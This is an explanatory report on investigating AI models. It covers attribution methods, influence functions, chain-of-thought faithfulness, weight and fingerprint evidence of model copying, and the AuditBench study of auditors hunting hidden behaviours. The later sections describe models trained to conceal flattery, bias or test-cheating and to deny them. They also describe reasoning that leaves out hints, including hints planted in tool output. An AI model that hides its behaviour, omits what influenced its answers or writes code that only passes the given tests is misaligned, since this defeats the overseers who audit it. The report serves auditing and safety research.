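Computing exact Shapley values takes four queries for two features and 2^20, or more than a million, for twenty. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, like LIME, tests only a sample of the combinations and fits a simple formula to the results, but it weights them so that the formula's coefficients estimate the Shapley values. With ten features, a copy of the input that shows only one of them counts 70 times as much as a copy that shows five.

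Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among methods that score features by adding up contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions. One is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But other reasonable conditions lead to other methods. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies, after counterexamples had undermined the original claims that it was unique.

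Integrated gradients and Shapley values can explain the same decision differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of its two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it alone limits the output. Shapley values give each input half, because neither raises the output without the other. Two expert witnesses using different methods could therefore disagree about what caused a decision without either making a mistake.

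### What it costs to do without the weights

An investigator can also estimate gradients from queries by slightly changing each of the photograph's 3,072 numbers, one at a time. This takes 3,073 queries, including one for the original photograph, while someone with the weights needs a single backward pass.

| Task, for one 32 by 32 colour picture | With the weights | With queries only |
|---|---|---|
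| One gradient | 1 backward pass | 3,073 queries |
| Integrated gradients, 20 to 300 points | 20 to 300 backward passes | 61,460 to 921,900 queries |
| Exact Shapley values for 20 patches | No general shortcut | 1,048,576 queries |
| LIME with 5,000 samples | Not needed | 5,000 queries |

Access to a model's weights mostly saves time in explaining its decisions. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks with the same output for every input also have the same gradients, so integrated gradients gives both the same scores, however differently they work inside. Someone with unlimited queries and very precise probabilities could in principle compute those scores without the weights, though few products offer either. LIME works even if the classifier returns only a label, because greying out whole patches of an image can change the label.

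The time LIME needs depends mainly on how long each query takes. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, explaining a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. Explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes. Someone who can reach the sign classifier only through the car's camera would have to hold thousands of altered signs in front of the camera.

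### What query-based explanations leave open

A LIME explanation describes the model's behaviour near one input. Even if the sticker decided the label in the crash photograph, it may have no effect on a different sign or in the rain, so the investigator has to test those cases separately. An explanation made of patches also can't show some kinds of behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", where no single patch is responsible. LIME would miss a backdoor that responds to a picture's overall style for the same reason. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also warns that LIME's explanations are uncertain because they are based on a random sample.

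The result also depends on what replaces the parts the software removes. Greying out patches produces pictures unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond to the grey holes rather than the missing sticker. In tables, the software usually fills the gaps with values from other people's records. To simplify the calculation, Kernel SHAP treats the features as independent, so it may query a loan model about a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

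The choice of reference group can reverse an explanation. For a model that adds up weighted features, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a feature's SHAP value as its weight times the difference between the feature's value and the average. Suppose a credit model adds 2 points for every £1,000 of income, and it rejects someone who earns £30,000. Their income contributed −20 points compared with a national average of £40,000, but +10 compared with a local average of £25,000. The developer can use the population the model learned from, while an outsider usually has to choose a reference group.

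All of this also assumes that the served model answers the investigator as it answers everyone else and is still the version involved in the incident. Casper and colleagues note that owners can manipulate black-box explanation methods to make a harmful decision appear to have an innocent reason.

### Tracing a decision to the training data

LIME identified "Posting" as an important word but couldn't explain why the classifier had learned to use it. Ribeiro and colleagues had to look at the training data to find the reason. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

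A simple count worked because the suspicious feature was a single word. Influence functions are a more general approach. They estimate how the trained model would differ if the developer had left out one training example, without training it again:

change in weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z with respect to the weights. The matrix H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights.

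In a toy model with one weight, training sets the weight to the average of 1, 1, 1 and 5, which is 2. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradient for the example 5 is 2 − 5 = −3, and H is 1. The formula predicts that leaving out the 5 would change the weight by −3/4, to 1.25. Retraining without the 5 would give 1, so the predicted change is in the right direction but somewhat too small. The error shrinks as each example becomes a smaller part of the training set.

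The software then uses the gradients of the model's output for the crash photograph to convert each change in the weights into a change in the probability of "speed limit". Doctored training photographs with the sticker should rank near the top. But if there are hundreds of them, leaving out any one would change little, so each might get a low score.

Influence functions need the model's weights to compute gradients. They also need the training data, both for the examples whose influence they measure and to compute the Hessian, H. For a model with 9.3 million weights, H has about 86 trillion entries, so software has to approximate it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list influence functions only under white-box access, which they define to include the training data. Outsiders usually can't use influence functions even on an open-weight model, because they don't have its training data.

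### Can a language model's stated reasoning stand in?

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. If this text reliably recorded what led to the answer, an investigator could read it to find out. Asking the model afterwards why it gave an answer is less useful, because the reply is new text rather than a record. Casper and colleagues note that such justifications tend not to match how the model reached its decision.

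Researchers plant hints in questions to test whether a model's chain of thought acknowledges what influenced its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted that answer as influenced, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The chain of thought did so for 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

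| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

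These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgement is measured. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas an earlier evaluation by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found only 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Some answers may also have changed for reasons other than the hint, in which case the reasoning should not have mentioned it.

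Still, in every version of the test, the reasoning given for a substantial share of influenced answers didn't mention the influence. So a suspicious instruction mentioned in the reasoning is a useful lead for the investigator to test, but an instruction may have changed the answer even if the reasoning leaves it out.

The omissions may be worse for agents, which read documents and use tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with cues about a user's preferences, placed either in the user's message or in text returned by a tool. All 15 models more often followed a cue without mentioning it when it came from a tool. Changing the prompt did not reliably close the gap. The test used single responses with prepared tool results, so the findings may not carry over to long tasks. But if a corrupted document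 led the financial firm's assistant to recommend the fraudulent product, its stated reasoning may be less likely to mention that influence than one from the user's message.

### How much of the reasoning providers show

Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short, and nobody asked the models to explain their reasoning there. Either way, an investigator who sees only the final answer misses most mentions of the hint.

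Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read everything it writes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full reasoning, and adds that the company's hosted models don't offer this. For those models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI provides a summary of the reasoning on request, and may require the customer's organisation to verify itself first.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. On newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the reasoning field is empty unless the customer asks for a summary, which a different model writes. Some models may also refuse to reveal their reasoning in the answer when asked. Google used to show Gemini's raw reasoning but replaced it with summaries. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*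 reports that developers objected, while Google's Logan Kilpatrick called the change "purely cosmetic". Google's *Gemini thinking* states that the summaries may be empty.

Summarizing a model's reasoning can lose more information. If the full reasoning mentions a suspicious instruction in one line out of several hundred, the summary may leave it out. Young's rates come from the models' own reasoning text, so they are of little use for estimating how often a summary written by another model keeps a mention of an influence.

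The full text of the reasoning may still exist, though. Anthropic includes an encrypted copy in its responses, so that the customer can send it back and the model can continue from it. OpenAI does the same when it doesn't store the conversation. A deployer that logged complete responses may therefore hold the reasoning from the time of an incident, but would need the developer to decrypt it.

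## How can an owner show that a deployed model was copied from theirs?

An owner who can get the suspect model's weights can compare them with their own, and a close match is strong evidence of copying even if the suspect model has since had a lot of further training. An owner who can only query the model has to rely on secret questions whose answers were planted in the original model in advance, or on statistical patterns in the suspect model's answers. Ordinary modifications to the model can weaken or erase both. None of these tests shows whether the other company had permission to use the model.

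### Four kinds of copying

Suppose a car maker suspects that a rival copied its sign classifier for use in a new car. The rival could have done this in several ways, and each leaves different evidence.

| What the rival did | What the two models share | What the owner can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Stole the weights | Nearly everything | Matching weights, planted watermarks, the same answers |
| Fine-tuned published weights against their licence | Most of the weights, slightly changed | The same signs, but fainter |
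| Reused the code or architecture and trained new weights | Layers and functions | Matching code and structure |
| Trained its own model on the classifier's answers (distillation) | Some behaviour | Similar answers, records of mass querying |

One model can have more than one source. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training one of Meta's Llama models on answers from its own R1 model. A comparison of weights would show that it was built from Meta's model, although much of the way it reasons comes from DeepSeek's.

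### Watermarks in the weights

Uchida and colleagues, in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), proposed hiding a string of bits in the weights of one layer. *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes the procedure. The owner averages the layer's filters, so that their order doesn't matter, and writes the averages out as a list, w. The owner then trains the model with an extra term in the loss:

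E(w) = E₀(w) + λ · E_R(w)

E₀ is the ordinary loss, E_R is large when the hidden bits are wrong, and λ sets how much E_R counts. To read a bit, the owner multiplies w by a secret list of numbers and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative.

For example, if w = (0.30, −0.20, 0.10) and the secret list is (1, 2, −1), the total is 0.30 − 0.40 − 0.10 = −0.20, so the bit is 0. If the owner wants a 1, training might move w to (0.35, −0.10, 0.05), which gives 0.35 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.10. Each weight has changed by 0.1 or less. An unrelated model would match all 64 bits of a 64-bit message about once in 1.8 × 10^19 tries, if each bit is independently as likely to be 0 as 1.

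According to *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021), the watermark barely affects accuracy and holds up well when someone sets a random share of the layer's weights to zero. But the owner has to prove that the secret lists existed before the dispute, because anyone who has a model's weights can work backwards to lists that produce any message.

### Comparing the weights directly

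An owner who planted no identifying mark in the model can still compare its weights with those of the suspected copy, but a number-by-number comparison is easy to defeat. A thief can shuffle the columns in one layer and adjust the next layer to match without changing the model's answers.

Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, describes a way around this for language models. Every language model has an embedding table, with one row of numbers for each token. The method takes the tokens that both models know, finds the rotation that best maps one table onto the other, and looks for the one-to-one pairing of columns closest to that rotation. A score c measures how close they are. For a table with n columns, a perfect match scores n. Since there are n! possible pairings, the chance that unrelated models would score this well is roughly:

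p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

To test the method, Zhang took a small Qwen model with 896 columns, replaced its tokenizer and embedding table with new ones, and continued training it. After 1.64 billion tokens, c was 94.5. The second factor was about 10^−1,939, but 896! is about 10^2,258, so the result was not significant. After 3.28 billion tokens, c was 179.6, giving a p-value of about 10^−4,750. The new table had come to resemble the old one because the model's other weights were still adapted to the old table.

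Adding noise ruins the model before it hides the match. When Zhang added noise as large as the weights to the embedding table of another small Qwen model, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing, but the match score stayed at 99.8% of its maximum.

Such tiny p-values rule out coincidence, but not every innocent explanation. Zhang trained four small models from two random starting points on two datasets. The models matched only when they shared a starting point, whether or not they shared training data. So a match shows that two models began from the same numbers. In principle, two companies' models could match without copying if the companies used the same design, software and random seed. The method also doesn't show which model came first, so the owner needs dates and other records to establish that.

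Other methods compare the models' internal computations. REEF gives both models the same inputs and measures how similar their activations are. *AttnDiff* (2026) describes a method that changes one word in a prompt and compares how each model's attention shifts. To use these methods, the owner needs a working copy of the suspect model as well as its weights.

### Secret questions

If the owner can only query the suspect model, they can use a backdoor as a watermark, as Adi and colleagues proposed in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018). The owner adds a small set of unusual inputs to the training data, each paired with an answer that other models are unlikely to give. A copy of the model should give the same answers. Zhang describes how this kind of test exposed a model called Llama3-V as a copy of MiniCPM. The questions were rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese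 writing, and the answers were their modern equivalents.

Suppose the owner has 20 secret questions, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the expected answer to each. If the questions are independent, the chance that it matches on at least k of them is:

P(k or more) = Σ C(20, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(20−j), for j from k to 20

| Matches required | Chance that an unrelated model passes |
|---|---|
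| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 5 | About 1 in 730,000 |
| 10 | About 2 × 10^−15 |
| 20 | 10^−40 |

The owner doesn't need all 20 matches. If fine-tuning has erased half of the planted answers, the other ten are still overwhelming evidence. But the number of matches required matters if the owner tests many products. If three matches were enough, a search through 1,000 unrelated models would wrongly identify about one as a copy. Requiring five lowers the expected number to about 0.001.

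These figures depend on the questions being independent. If the questions are similar, a model that gives the expected answer to one may do so for all. In the worst case, 20 matches are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance of a false match is 1% instead of 10^−40. The owner should therefore vary the questions and measure the 1% rate on models known to be unrelated. They should also deposit the questions with a third party before testing the suspected copy. Otherwise they could query both models until they found 20 odd answers in common.

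### How well planted fingerprints survive

With language models, researchers usually call these planted question-and-answer pairs fingerprints. People who copy a model often fine-tune it, merge it with another model by averaging their weights, or quantize it (store the weights with less precision). Quantization seems to do little harm to fingerprints, which survived it almost intact in both *FPEdit* (2025) and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026).

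The results for fine-tuning vary much more. *DNF* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on small samples from two public datasets, the success rate of one fingerprint, HashChain, fell to 0%, while that of another, IF, stayed at 100%. But in *KinGuard* (2026), which used up to 52,000 training examples, a version of IF was unreliable after fine-tuning, and merging quickly erased it. The two papers used different versions of IF and different amounts of data, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that a fingerprint that survives one round of fine-tuning may not survive another.

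Merging is often the harder test, because it dilutes the weights that hold the fingerprint. *FPEdit* found that most fingerprints faded as the share of the clean model increased, except one that used tokens the models had rarely seen in training. The clean model had learned almost nothing about those tokens, so merging it in did little to overwrite the planted answer.

KinGuard's own fingerprint survived merging at close to 100%. However, nearly all of these papers introduce a new fingerprint and find that it beats older ones. Few test what happens when a copier knows which method the owner used and tries to remove the fingerprint.

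### Fingerprints that nobody planted

An owner who planted nothing can look for habits that a copy would inherit. Comparing the text of the answers works poorly, because language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, compare probabilities instead. Their method, TOPF, has four steps:

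1. Send the suspect model a set of ordinary prompts and save its answers.
2. Run each answer through the owner's model and several unrelated public models, and record how probable each of them finds every token.
3. Use a small trained network to compress these probabilities into a fingerprint.
4. Check whether the fingerprint is closer to that of the owner's model than to those of the unrelated ones.

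A copy tends to produce words to which the original also assigns high probability, even when the two models generate different sentences. The owner needs only text from the suspect model, because they compute all the probabilities on models they already have.

Yang and colleagues tested TOPF and several older methods on copies of six models. Some copies had only a new system prompt or a document store, while others had been fine-tuned, merged or quantized. The table shows the share of copies each method detected at a false positive rate of 3% on unrelated models.

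| Method | What it needs from the suspect | Copies of three reasoning models | Copies of three standard models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Weights | 91% to 92% | 89% to 90% |
| PDF | Weights | 83% to 92% | 89% to 90% |
| REEF | Activations | 73% to 92% | 49% to 90% |
| TOPF | Text | 89% to 93% | 54% to 100% |
| TRAP | Text | Did not work | 51% to 74% |
| LLMmap | Text | 39% to 76% | 41% to 43% |

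TOPF came close to the white-box methods on five of the six models, but caught only 54% of the copies of Llama 3.1. A false-positive rate of 3% is also high for accusing someone of copying, since an owner who screened 100 unrelated products would flag about three of them. A TOPF match is a good reason to ask for the weights, but weak evidence by itself.

### Distillation

Distillation is the hardest kind of copying to prove, because the new model may share no weights or code with the original. The experiment with four small models suggests that comparing weights won't reveal it. Secret questions won't reveal distillation either, unless the copier happened to send those questions to the original and train on the answers.

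Similar answers are weak evidence of copying, because two models can learn the same habits from the same public data. For example, a model that outputs another company's name as its own may only have been trained on web data that included that company's chatbot transcripts.

The LeafBench benchmark, described in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), includes some distilled models among its 149 versions of seven base models. But Zhang's method, which detects only shared weights, classified the models in LeafBench perfectly. This suggests that the distilled models also started from the original's weights, like the DeepSeek model built on Llama. If so, good results on LeafBench are weak evidence that a method would detect a model that a rival trained from scratch on the original's answers.

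The owner might do better with a watermark that slightly shifts the word choice in every answer, since a model trained on enough of these answers could pick up the same preference. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, warn that paraphrasing can remove such a watermark from text. A copier could therefore paraphrase the answers before training on them. The best evidence may be the owner's records of who sent millions of queries.

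### Matching code: the YoloV10 case

Oygenblik and colleagues tested how well their tool, ZEN, could support a licence claim about code. In their hypothetical case, Ultralytics, the company behind the vision model YoloV8, suspected another product of breaking its licence. The suspect was YoloV10, which researchers at Tsinghua University had built as a legitimate extension of YoloV8. ZEN recovered the model and its code from a copy of the computer's memory and compared them with a library of seven base models.

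YoloV8 was the closest match. The similarity was 0.34 for structure, 0.92 for code and 0.77 combined. These figures, like others in the paper, fit a weighting of about one quarter for structure and three quarters for code:

0.25 × 0.34 + 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.775

So the high combined score comes almost entirely from the code. ZEN also found modules in memory with "ultralytics" in their names. This is directly relevant evidence if a licence covers code, and Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that an investigator could present it in court.

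The structure score compares the number and shape of the layers, the number of parameters and the connections between layers, but ignores the values of the weights, so the match with YoloV8 is not evidence that anyone copied its weights. Someone who downloaded the public code and trained a model from scratch could get the same score as someone who stole the trained model. ZEN also matches Llama 3 to Llama 2, with 0.99 for structure and 0.62 for code, although Meta trained new weights for Llama 3. The score measures shared design and code, but can't show whether the reuse broke a licence, which it hadn't in this case.

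### Pangu: public weights and a denial

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parts, called experts. Huawei's *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) presents a way of grouping the experts to spread the work evenly across devices. Within days of the release, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model by expanding Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B into a mixture of experts and training it further.

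The claim rested on a simple measurement, the PDF method in the table above. In each layer, Yoon and colleagues calculated how widely the weights in each of four attention matrices were spread, using the standard deviation. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread rises and falls from the first layer to the last. They then correlated Pangu's curves with Qwen's:

(0.867 + 0.928 + 0.939 + 0.973) / 4 = 0.927

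Most other pairs among the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, though some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. The method also closely matched models known to share an origin, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had expanded from a smaller one.

Twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated models score this high. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later tested the method on a larger set of more than 110 pairs. Pairs that shared a base model scored high, which fits the accusation. But the scores of independently trained pairs overlapped with those of pairs from the same series, even around 0.92. These scores are normalised, so 0.92 may not be directly comparable with 0.927. Still, the result makes the Pangu score look less exceptional than it did in the original comparison.

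Huawei denied the claim on 5 July. The company's Noah's Ark Lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend hardware and had not continued training another company's model, The Decoder reports. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code. That would explain similar code but not similar weights.

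The accusers deleted their analysis from GitHub, and zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPOST, describes the author as an unnamed person who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The deletion and the author's anonymity matter less than in most disputes, because both sets of weights were public and anyone could repeat the calculation. But outsiders could not check Huawei's account of the training. Saved copies of the model from the first days of training would show whether it began from random numbers or from Qwen's weights, but only Huawei would have them. The public evidence has not settled the dispute, and Zhang lists Pangu Pro MoE as a model of unclear origin.

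### Composer 2: hidden weights and an admission

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on someone else's model. Cursor hosts Composer 2, so outsiders couldn't examine its weights. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found the origin within hours by routing the tool's network traffic through a program on their own computer. One request contained the model's internal name, which *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* gives as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

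A name alone doesn't prove a model's origin, because an engineer could have left it over from an earlier experiment. Cursor's admission settled the question. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes the company's Lee Robinson as saying that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then named Kimi K2.5 as the base and described the further training on code.

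Cursor had permission to build on Moonshot's model, Kimi, but failed to say that it had done so. Moonshot said, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, that Cursor used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks, as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". Before the admission, the missing credit had looked like a possible breach of Kimi's licence, which requires large commercial products to credit the model.

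Testing could not have revealed that agreement. If Cursor had given the model a neutral name, outsiders would have had only its answers as evidence, and the model had been retrained far more than most fingerprint tests cover.

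## Does looking inside a model reveal more than questioning it?

It depends on what the investigator wants to know. In a test on 56 models with hidden behaviours, an AI investigator did best with tools that only send a model text and read its output. Tools that read or change the model's activations helped on the easiest models but not on the hardest. However, the best text tools need more control over the input than an ordinary chat product gives. Internal access has been most useful for questions that conversation can't settle, such as how a model would act if it didn't recognise a test.

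### The argument in 2024

Casper and colleagues argued for white-box access in 2024, when outside audits of the leading models relied almost entirely on queries. One of their reasons was that gradients make it much easier to find inputs that cause a model to fail. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by running gradient searches on an open-weight model and reusing the resulting text on the closed ones. Such searches also find strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

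Casper and colleagues also argue that a tester who can fine-tune a model can check whether an ability is gone or only suppressed. They cite experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples almost completely undid models' training to refuse dangerous requests. Shone and Dunlap (2026) support this point in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which examined public models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

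Casper and colleagues also argued that examining a model's internals can reveal why it fails, while querying it shows only how it behaves. Querying can prove that a model has a failure, but it can't prove that the model has none, because nobody can try every input. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. An auditor limited to queries can only try examples, but one who can see the model's activations can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, so its answers are unlikely to depend on them.

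If the classifier succeeds, though, the auditor learns only that the information is there, not that it changed any answers. Casper and colleagues also acknowledged that gradient searches are harder with text than with images, and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Their paper surveys techniques and doesn't run white-box and black-box ones on the same models, so it couldn't show how much an auditor gains in practice from white-box access.

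### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, while others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions or give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The team made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Half learned the behaviour from 6,000 sample chats, 3,000 of which showed it. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The team then trained every model not to admit to the behaviour. They collected prompts that had drawn out an admission, removed the admission from the answers and trained the models on the edited answers. For half of the models, this training also penalised the original admissions.

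The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run it wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the ten to be right. This standard is generous because in a real case someone would still have to work out which guess was correct. The experiment included 16 runs for each of 13 set-ups on every model, or 11,648 runs in total.

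The basic set-up allowed only chat, including the ability to write the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). The other 12 each added one tool. Four were black-box tools:

- **Text completion** gives the model raw text, without any chat formatting, and lets it continue.
- **User sampling** inserts the marker that opens a user's message, so that the model writes what a user might say.
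- **Prefilling** supplies the opening words of the model's reply, and the model has to carry on from there.
- **Petri** is an automated tester. The investigator could read summaries and transcripts of the 50 most suspicious conversations it had held with the model.

Text completion, user sampling and prefilling also came in an assisted form, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. The five remaining set-ups used white-box tools:

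- **A sparse autoencoder** is a separate network that splits activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as AI regulation.
- **The logit lens** applies the model's last step to activations from a middle layer, which shows what words the model would produce if it stopped there.
- **An activation oracle** is a language model that researchers have trained to describe another model's activations in plain language.
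- **Steering vectors** change the activations while the model writes. The team tried one meant to make the model more honest and another meant to make it confess.

To make the honesty vector, the team subtracted the activations for a dishonest answer from those for an honest one. They then added 0.75 times the result to the activations at every token:

a′ = a + 0.75 × (a_honest − a_dishonest)

If the honest answer gives activations of (2.0, 0.5) and the dishonest one gives (1.0, 1.5), the difference is (1.0, −1.0). Adding 0.75 times this difference to an activation of (1.2, 1.0) gives (1.95, 0.25).

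The table shows the overall results for the black-box set-ups and for honesty steering.

| Set-up | What the investigator must control | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Messages and system prompt | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts | Messages and system prompt | 30.9% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, unassisted | The exact text the model receives | 34.5% to 35.0% |
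| Assisted prefilling | The exact text the model receives | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | The exact text the model receives | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | The exact text the model receives | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | Activations | 22.3% |

Assisted text completion scored highest overall, at 58.0%, mainly because of its results on models that had learned from documents. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those with milder secrecy training and 82.6% on those with stricter secrecy training. The overall figure implies an average of only about 31% on models that had learned from chats. The method probably worked better on the document-trained models because continuing raw text closely resembles their training.

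White-box tools also did better on some kinds of model than on others.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Secrecy training | Average of the five white-box set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9%, against 40.2% for plain chat |
| Chats | Milder | About the same as plain chat |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points below plain chat |
| Chats | Stricter | 3.8 points below plain chat |

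Honesty steering pulls these averages down. On the easiest models, in the top row, it did 11 points worse than plain chat, so the other four set-ups must have averaged about 51%. Over all 56 models it did 13.2 points worse. If it was about as harmful on the models with stricter secrecy training, it accounts for 2.6 points of the drop there. The remaining point or so could easily be chance, because plain chat had only 224 runs in each group. So apart from honesty steering, the white-box tools probably did little harm on the hardest models, but they didn't help. On the models in the bottom row, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

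The comparison wasn't quite even. The helper could tailor 100 inputs to a hint from the investigator, while the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle always used the same 50 general prompts. If a behaviour appears only with Anthropic's researchers, activations from general prompts may contain no sign of it. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model, which probably makes white-box tools look better than they would on a behaviour that arose by accident.

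### Why good evidence often didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up relevant evidence without improving the investigation. The investigator often barely used its tools. It never tried unassisted text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's reply, it often used words the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling.

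Some tools also hindered the investigator. Under honesty steering, models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads. With Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with plain chat. It found the model's concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without the summaries.

Even accurate evidence can be hard to turn into the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found a feature related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was very close to the right answer. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

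White-box evidence worked better when it suggested an obvious next question. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a user asked about specific laws. On the easiest version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using plain chat. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy and find the behaviour in eight runs. The investigator found it in 14 runs with the activation oracle, but in 15 with assisted prefilling and 15 with assisted text completion, neither of which reads activations.

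No white-box tool helped the investigator discover that the model favoured Anthropic's researchers. With assisted user sampling, the investigator found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. When made to write the user's message, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the investigator what to test.

### What an outsider can use

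These results look encouraging for people without access to a model's internals, but "black-box" here covers different levels of access. Someone who runs a model on their own machine controls every token it receives, so they can leave out the chat formatting or start the user's turn or the model's reply. A hosted chat product normally adds the formatting itself. Sheshadri and colleagues describe only their basic chat tools as similar to what most commercial interfaces offer.

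Companies can allow or withdraw these features separately for each model, so an investigator has to check what the interface accepts. If it accepts only messages and a system prompt, the relevant result is 35.5%, not 58.0%. Plain chat might do better with a helper to write varied questions, but none of the 13 set-ups tried that. Petri came closest, but its default scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which few of these models had learned. It still succeeded in 41 of 64 runs on the model that defers to mistaken users, compared with 17 for plain chat, perhaps because that behaviour shows up more in long conversations.

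Having the weights can help even when white-box tools don't, because it lets the investigator use the best black-box tools. A developer could also make those tools available through a raw-text interface, without sharing the weights.

### When the written reasoning reveals the bias

How well questioning works also depends on how much a model writes about its reasons. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with a bias. Some leaned toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, some toward aggressive treatment for young patients, and some toward low doses for Asian patients. The training covered only the choice of answer, and the models wrote out reasoning later, when prompted to think step by step.

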